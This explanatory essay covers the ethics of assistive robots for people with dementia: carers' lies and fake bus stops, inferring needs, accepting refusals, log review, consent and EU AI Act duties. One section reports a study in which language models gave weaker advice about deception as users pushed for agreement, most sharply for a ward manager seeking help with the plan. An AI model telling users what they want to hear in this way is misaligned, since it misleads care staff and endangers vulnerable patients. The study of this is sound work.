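Carers sometimes withhold the truth because it would hurt. For their study, a member of Murray's team worked as a nurse on two dementia wards and wrote down everything staff told patients that was not the whole truth, a definition broad enough to include calling a patient "pet". In 338 hours she recorded 250 such statements from 63 members of staff, or about three every four hours.

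Some of the lies worked. A patient who kept calling for their mother grew calm when a healthcare assistant said the mother was at home and fine. But another patient took none of his antidepressant and antipsychotic tablets, even after two nurses told him that the tablets were for "all sorts of things", that the doctor insisted, and that one of the nurses had already taken hers. Murray and colleagues conclude that a lie's effect depends mostly on the teller's motive and manner. That is plausible, but the observer had to judge both the staff's motives and the patients' reactions, and the study didn't compare lies with truthful answers given just as kindly.

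The hardest case is probably deciding whether to tell someone with dementia that their spouse has died. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* sets out the reasons on each side. A woman who knows that her husband has died can go to the funeral, and she may be less confused by his absence. If she forgets, she may go through the shock again every time someone tells her. But a lie can harm her even when she believes it. *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* argues that well-meant deception can deepen a person's exclusion, because it treats her as someone who can't cope with the truth or take part in a real conversation. It also commits other people to the lie. Staff in *Care That Matters* felt forced to keep up lies that families had begun, and one resident whose husband had died years earlier was told that he was at the cottage with their son.

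Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, describe a scale that runs from distraction, through going along with a mistaken belief, to outright lies, which are acceptable only as a last resort against serious harm. In one example, a man told his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. They note that other people usually make these decisions for the person with dementia. From their review of 26 studies, they also couldn't establish which features of a robot's design lead people with dementia to form false beliefs about it.

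Lying to a person can also mislead a robot that learns from her behavior. Suppose it tells a woman every morning that her family is coming soon, so that she will get dressed. Her getting dressed is then no evidence that she wants to be dressed, and if she spends the day at the window waiting for them, the software may wrongly infer that she likes the view. A robot can often respond without lying. If she asks for her husband, it can ask her what he was like, or fetch someone to sit with her.

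### Language models and the fictional bus stop

Since the early 2000s, some German nursing homes have put up bus stops where no bus comes. A resident who is anxious to leave may sit there and wait, which is safer than wandering off and gentler than locking her in. According to a German position paper from 2019, such pretenses are acceptable only if they help the individual, nothing else suitable is available, and the main purpose isn't to save staff work.

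Staff and developers may well ask a language model for advice on ideas like the fake bus stop. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, tested whether the advice depends on how they ask. He put five versions of the question to each of four models five times, for 100 answers in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, marked every answer out of seven. For example, an answer earned a point for mentioning that the bus stop deceives people, for insisting that each resident be assessed separately, or for recommending honest alternatives first.

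| How the user asked | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Nurse asking for arguments for and against | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Nurse who has heard that it works well | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Nurse with agitated patients, asking for a recommendation | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Ward manager with a supportive team, asking for help to introduce it | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

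Scores fell as the pressure to agree rose, with rank correlations between −0.54 and −0.73. Kolb interprets this as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The fall was uneven, however. Averaged over the four models, the scores were 5.9, 6.1, 4.6, 5.6 and 2.3, so most of the fall came with the ward manager. She was also the only one who asked for help carrying out the plan instead of an opinion on it, which may explain part of the fall. Kolb adds that the models may have believed her claims about other homes' good experiences. No human checked the marking, and newer models may behave differently.

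Even so, a good adviser would mention the deception to a manager who only wanted to know where to put the bench, and Mistral Large almost never earned a point in that version. Anyone who uses a language model to check a robot's routines should therefore give it a neutral description, preferably written by someone who didn't propose the routine.

### The harm of not inferring

A robot that acted only on what people say they want would also harm people, because it would do nothing about pain they didn't report. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues found pain in about twice as many nursing-home residents by observing them as by asking them, so at least 14% of the residents showed signs of pain that they hadn't reported.

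A robot that acts only with permission can cause harm by holding back. A woman who wrongly believes that she has eaten lunch will turn it down. Someone who keeps refusing to wash may get a urinary infection, and other people may start to avoid her. Kubota and colleagues also mention a person who climbs on an unsteady chair to reach a cupboard, where a robot that needed permission could only watch. It is unknown how often robots would cause harm this way.

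Accepting every answer can harm a person, even when it looks respectful. For example, a man may say yes to any question about his pill out of politeness, and if the robot accepts that answer, he goes without the medicine. Doing nothing also relies on an inference, that someone who doesn't ask for anything doesn't need anything.

Sometimes a robot can get a person to state a need, so that nobody has to guess it. Cooney and colleagues cite an older person who told a small robot about their arthritis within earshot of carers, who could then do something about it.

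### Taking no for an answer

*Dissent* is refusal shown by word, gesture or behaviour, including by someone who may lack the legal capacity to decide. Kubota and colleagues report general agreement that people with dementia may withdraw their consent at any time, in words or by showing distress. For a robot, this means noticing the refusal, stopping, moving back and recording it. COACH could not notice a refusal when a woman at the sink told it "No thank you".

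Accepting a refusal is riskiest with medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman refuses her heart tablet on 30% of mornings, and half the time accepts it if the robot comes back later. One more offer reduces the missed doses to 15% of mornings, and two reduce them to 7.5%. Ten more would prevent nearly all of them, but by the tenth she would be giving in rather than agreeing. It seems fair to allow two more offers and then refer the refusal to a nurse, who can judge how important the dose is. The robot should not hide the tablet in yoghurt or say that her daughter insists. Under this rule she will miss a drug she needs on some mornings, and her family should know this before they accept it.

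A robot can also see dissent where there is none. If it treats a turned head as a refusal, it may take lunch away from a hungry woman who was looking out of the window. Leaving the plate within reach would let her keep eating, and would do no harm if she had meant to refuse.

### Trial runs and expiry dates

When a robot isn't sure what someone needs, it can start with whatever is easiest to undo, such as offering a cushion before a painkiller. This limits the damage from a wrong guess but, like graded help, can be too slow in an emergency. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. Deleting a week of video, for example, doesn't make the family forget what they saw. If the person won't remember what the robot tried, asking her about it afterwards is little use, so someone has to judge by how she behaved at the time.

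Inferred preferences could also expire. After 90 days, say, the robot would check "likes tea at four" again, keeping the old entry on file. With 40 such preferences, it would have to check one roughly every other day, which is a lot of questions for someone who tires easily. It could do most of the checking without asking by sometimes putting juice next to the tea. This would also show whether the person had been drinking tea only because the robot always served it. But familiar routines help many people with dementia keep track of the day, so even small experiments may unsettle them. An entry for a forty-year habit should expire much later than a guess from last month. Expiry dates don't help with preferences that change within a day, so the robot also needs separate entries for morning and evening.

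### Logs and outside reviewers

A log that separates what the person said from what the software inferred would have shown that the yoghurt entry was a guess. But the software can still put an entry in the wrong category. If a woman sighs "all right, then" when the robot suggests a shower, and the software records this as a stated preference for showers, a weak inference looks like her own decision. Keeping her actual words helps, but it puts more of her private life on record and gives busy carers more to read. Cooney and colleagues propose storing reports on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This would stop anyone from rewriting the log, but it would also make false entries permanent.

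They also want independent systems to monitor care from time to time. Someone from outside the household, such as a nurse or an advocate, could do something similar by reading a random sample of the log. If 10% of entries are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 45%. The reviewer also has to recognise the mistake, and a false entry such as "prefers yoghurt" can look plausible. It would help to start with entries that save a carer work, and to spend an hour with the person receiving care. This costs money, and a stranger gets to read about her nights and her trips to the bathroom.

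Reviewers could also settle who is responsible for what. Kubota and colleagues describe a person who loves baking, a carer who doesn't want her to use the oven, and a clinician who advises against desserts. If the robot learns from all three and the person burns herself, it may be hard to tell whose instruction it followed. People then tend to blame whoever was closest, even if that person had little control over the robot. Such misplaced blame is less likely if the review records beforehand who decided about the oven.

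### Consent given early and renewed

Kubota and colleagues describe three ways to get consent for an assistive robot: the person can give it herself while she is able to, she can leave instructions for later, or someone else can decide for her. The researchers they cite suggest combining these and asking again at intervals, which they call ongoing consent.

The man with the shoe reminder shows why asking once isn't enough. He agreed to it before living with it, then changed his mind. Renewing consent works less well for a woman who agrees to everything, because she will agree each time. A carer can look at whether she goes to the robot, avoids it or covers its camera with a tea towel.

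People can also become distressed by something they agreed to earlier. Suppose a woman agreed two years ago to a bathroom sensor that might give early warning of infections, and now its small red light frightens her. Switching it off, at least until someone has tried covering the light, would respect her objection, but an infection may go unnoticed. If it stays on because she once agreed to it, it will frighten her several times a day for a benefit she no longer understands. The best time to ask what she would want in this situation, and who should decide if she can't, is when she first agrees to the sensor.

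### What EU law says

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended this, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It could well cover a robot that talked people with dementia out of their savings, but it would not cover a robot that wrongly guessed someone wanted tea.

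Emotion recognition is illegal only in workplaces and education, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and counts as high-risk elsewhere. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, so software that looks only for pain in a person's face isn't emotion recognition, but software that looks for sadness or contentment is. *Recital 44* expresses serious doubts about the science behind such systems, partly because even one person shows the same emotion differently at different times. A care home is also a workplace, so a robot there should presumably not read the emotions of staff. The ban exempts systems with strictly medical or safety purposes, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX.

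Both bans have applied since February 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendment did not suspend them. Transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* requires whoever operates a system that analyses people's emotions to inform those people. However, the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from operators' duties, so a daughter who runs the robot in her mother's home would not have to inform her mother. Even where the duty applies, someone with dementia may forget the notice within hours.

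The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delayed technical standards as one reason. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

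The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the things that can make AI in a product high-risk. It now excludes software that only assists users or adds convenience. This exclusion would probably exempt a robot that just suggests tea and exercise from the high-risk rules, but it might not exempt one sold to prevent falls. For robots that count as machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
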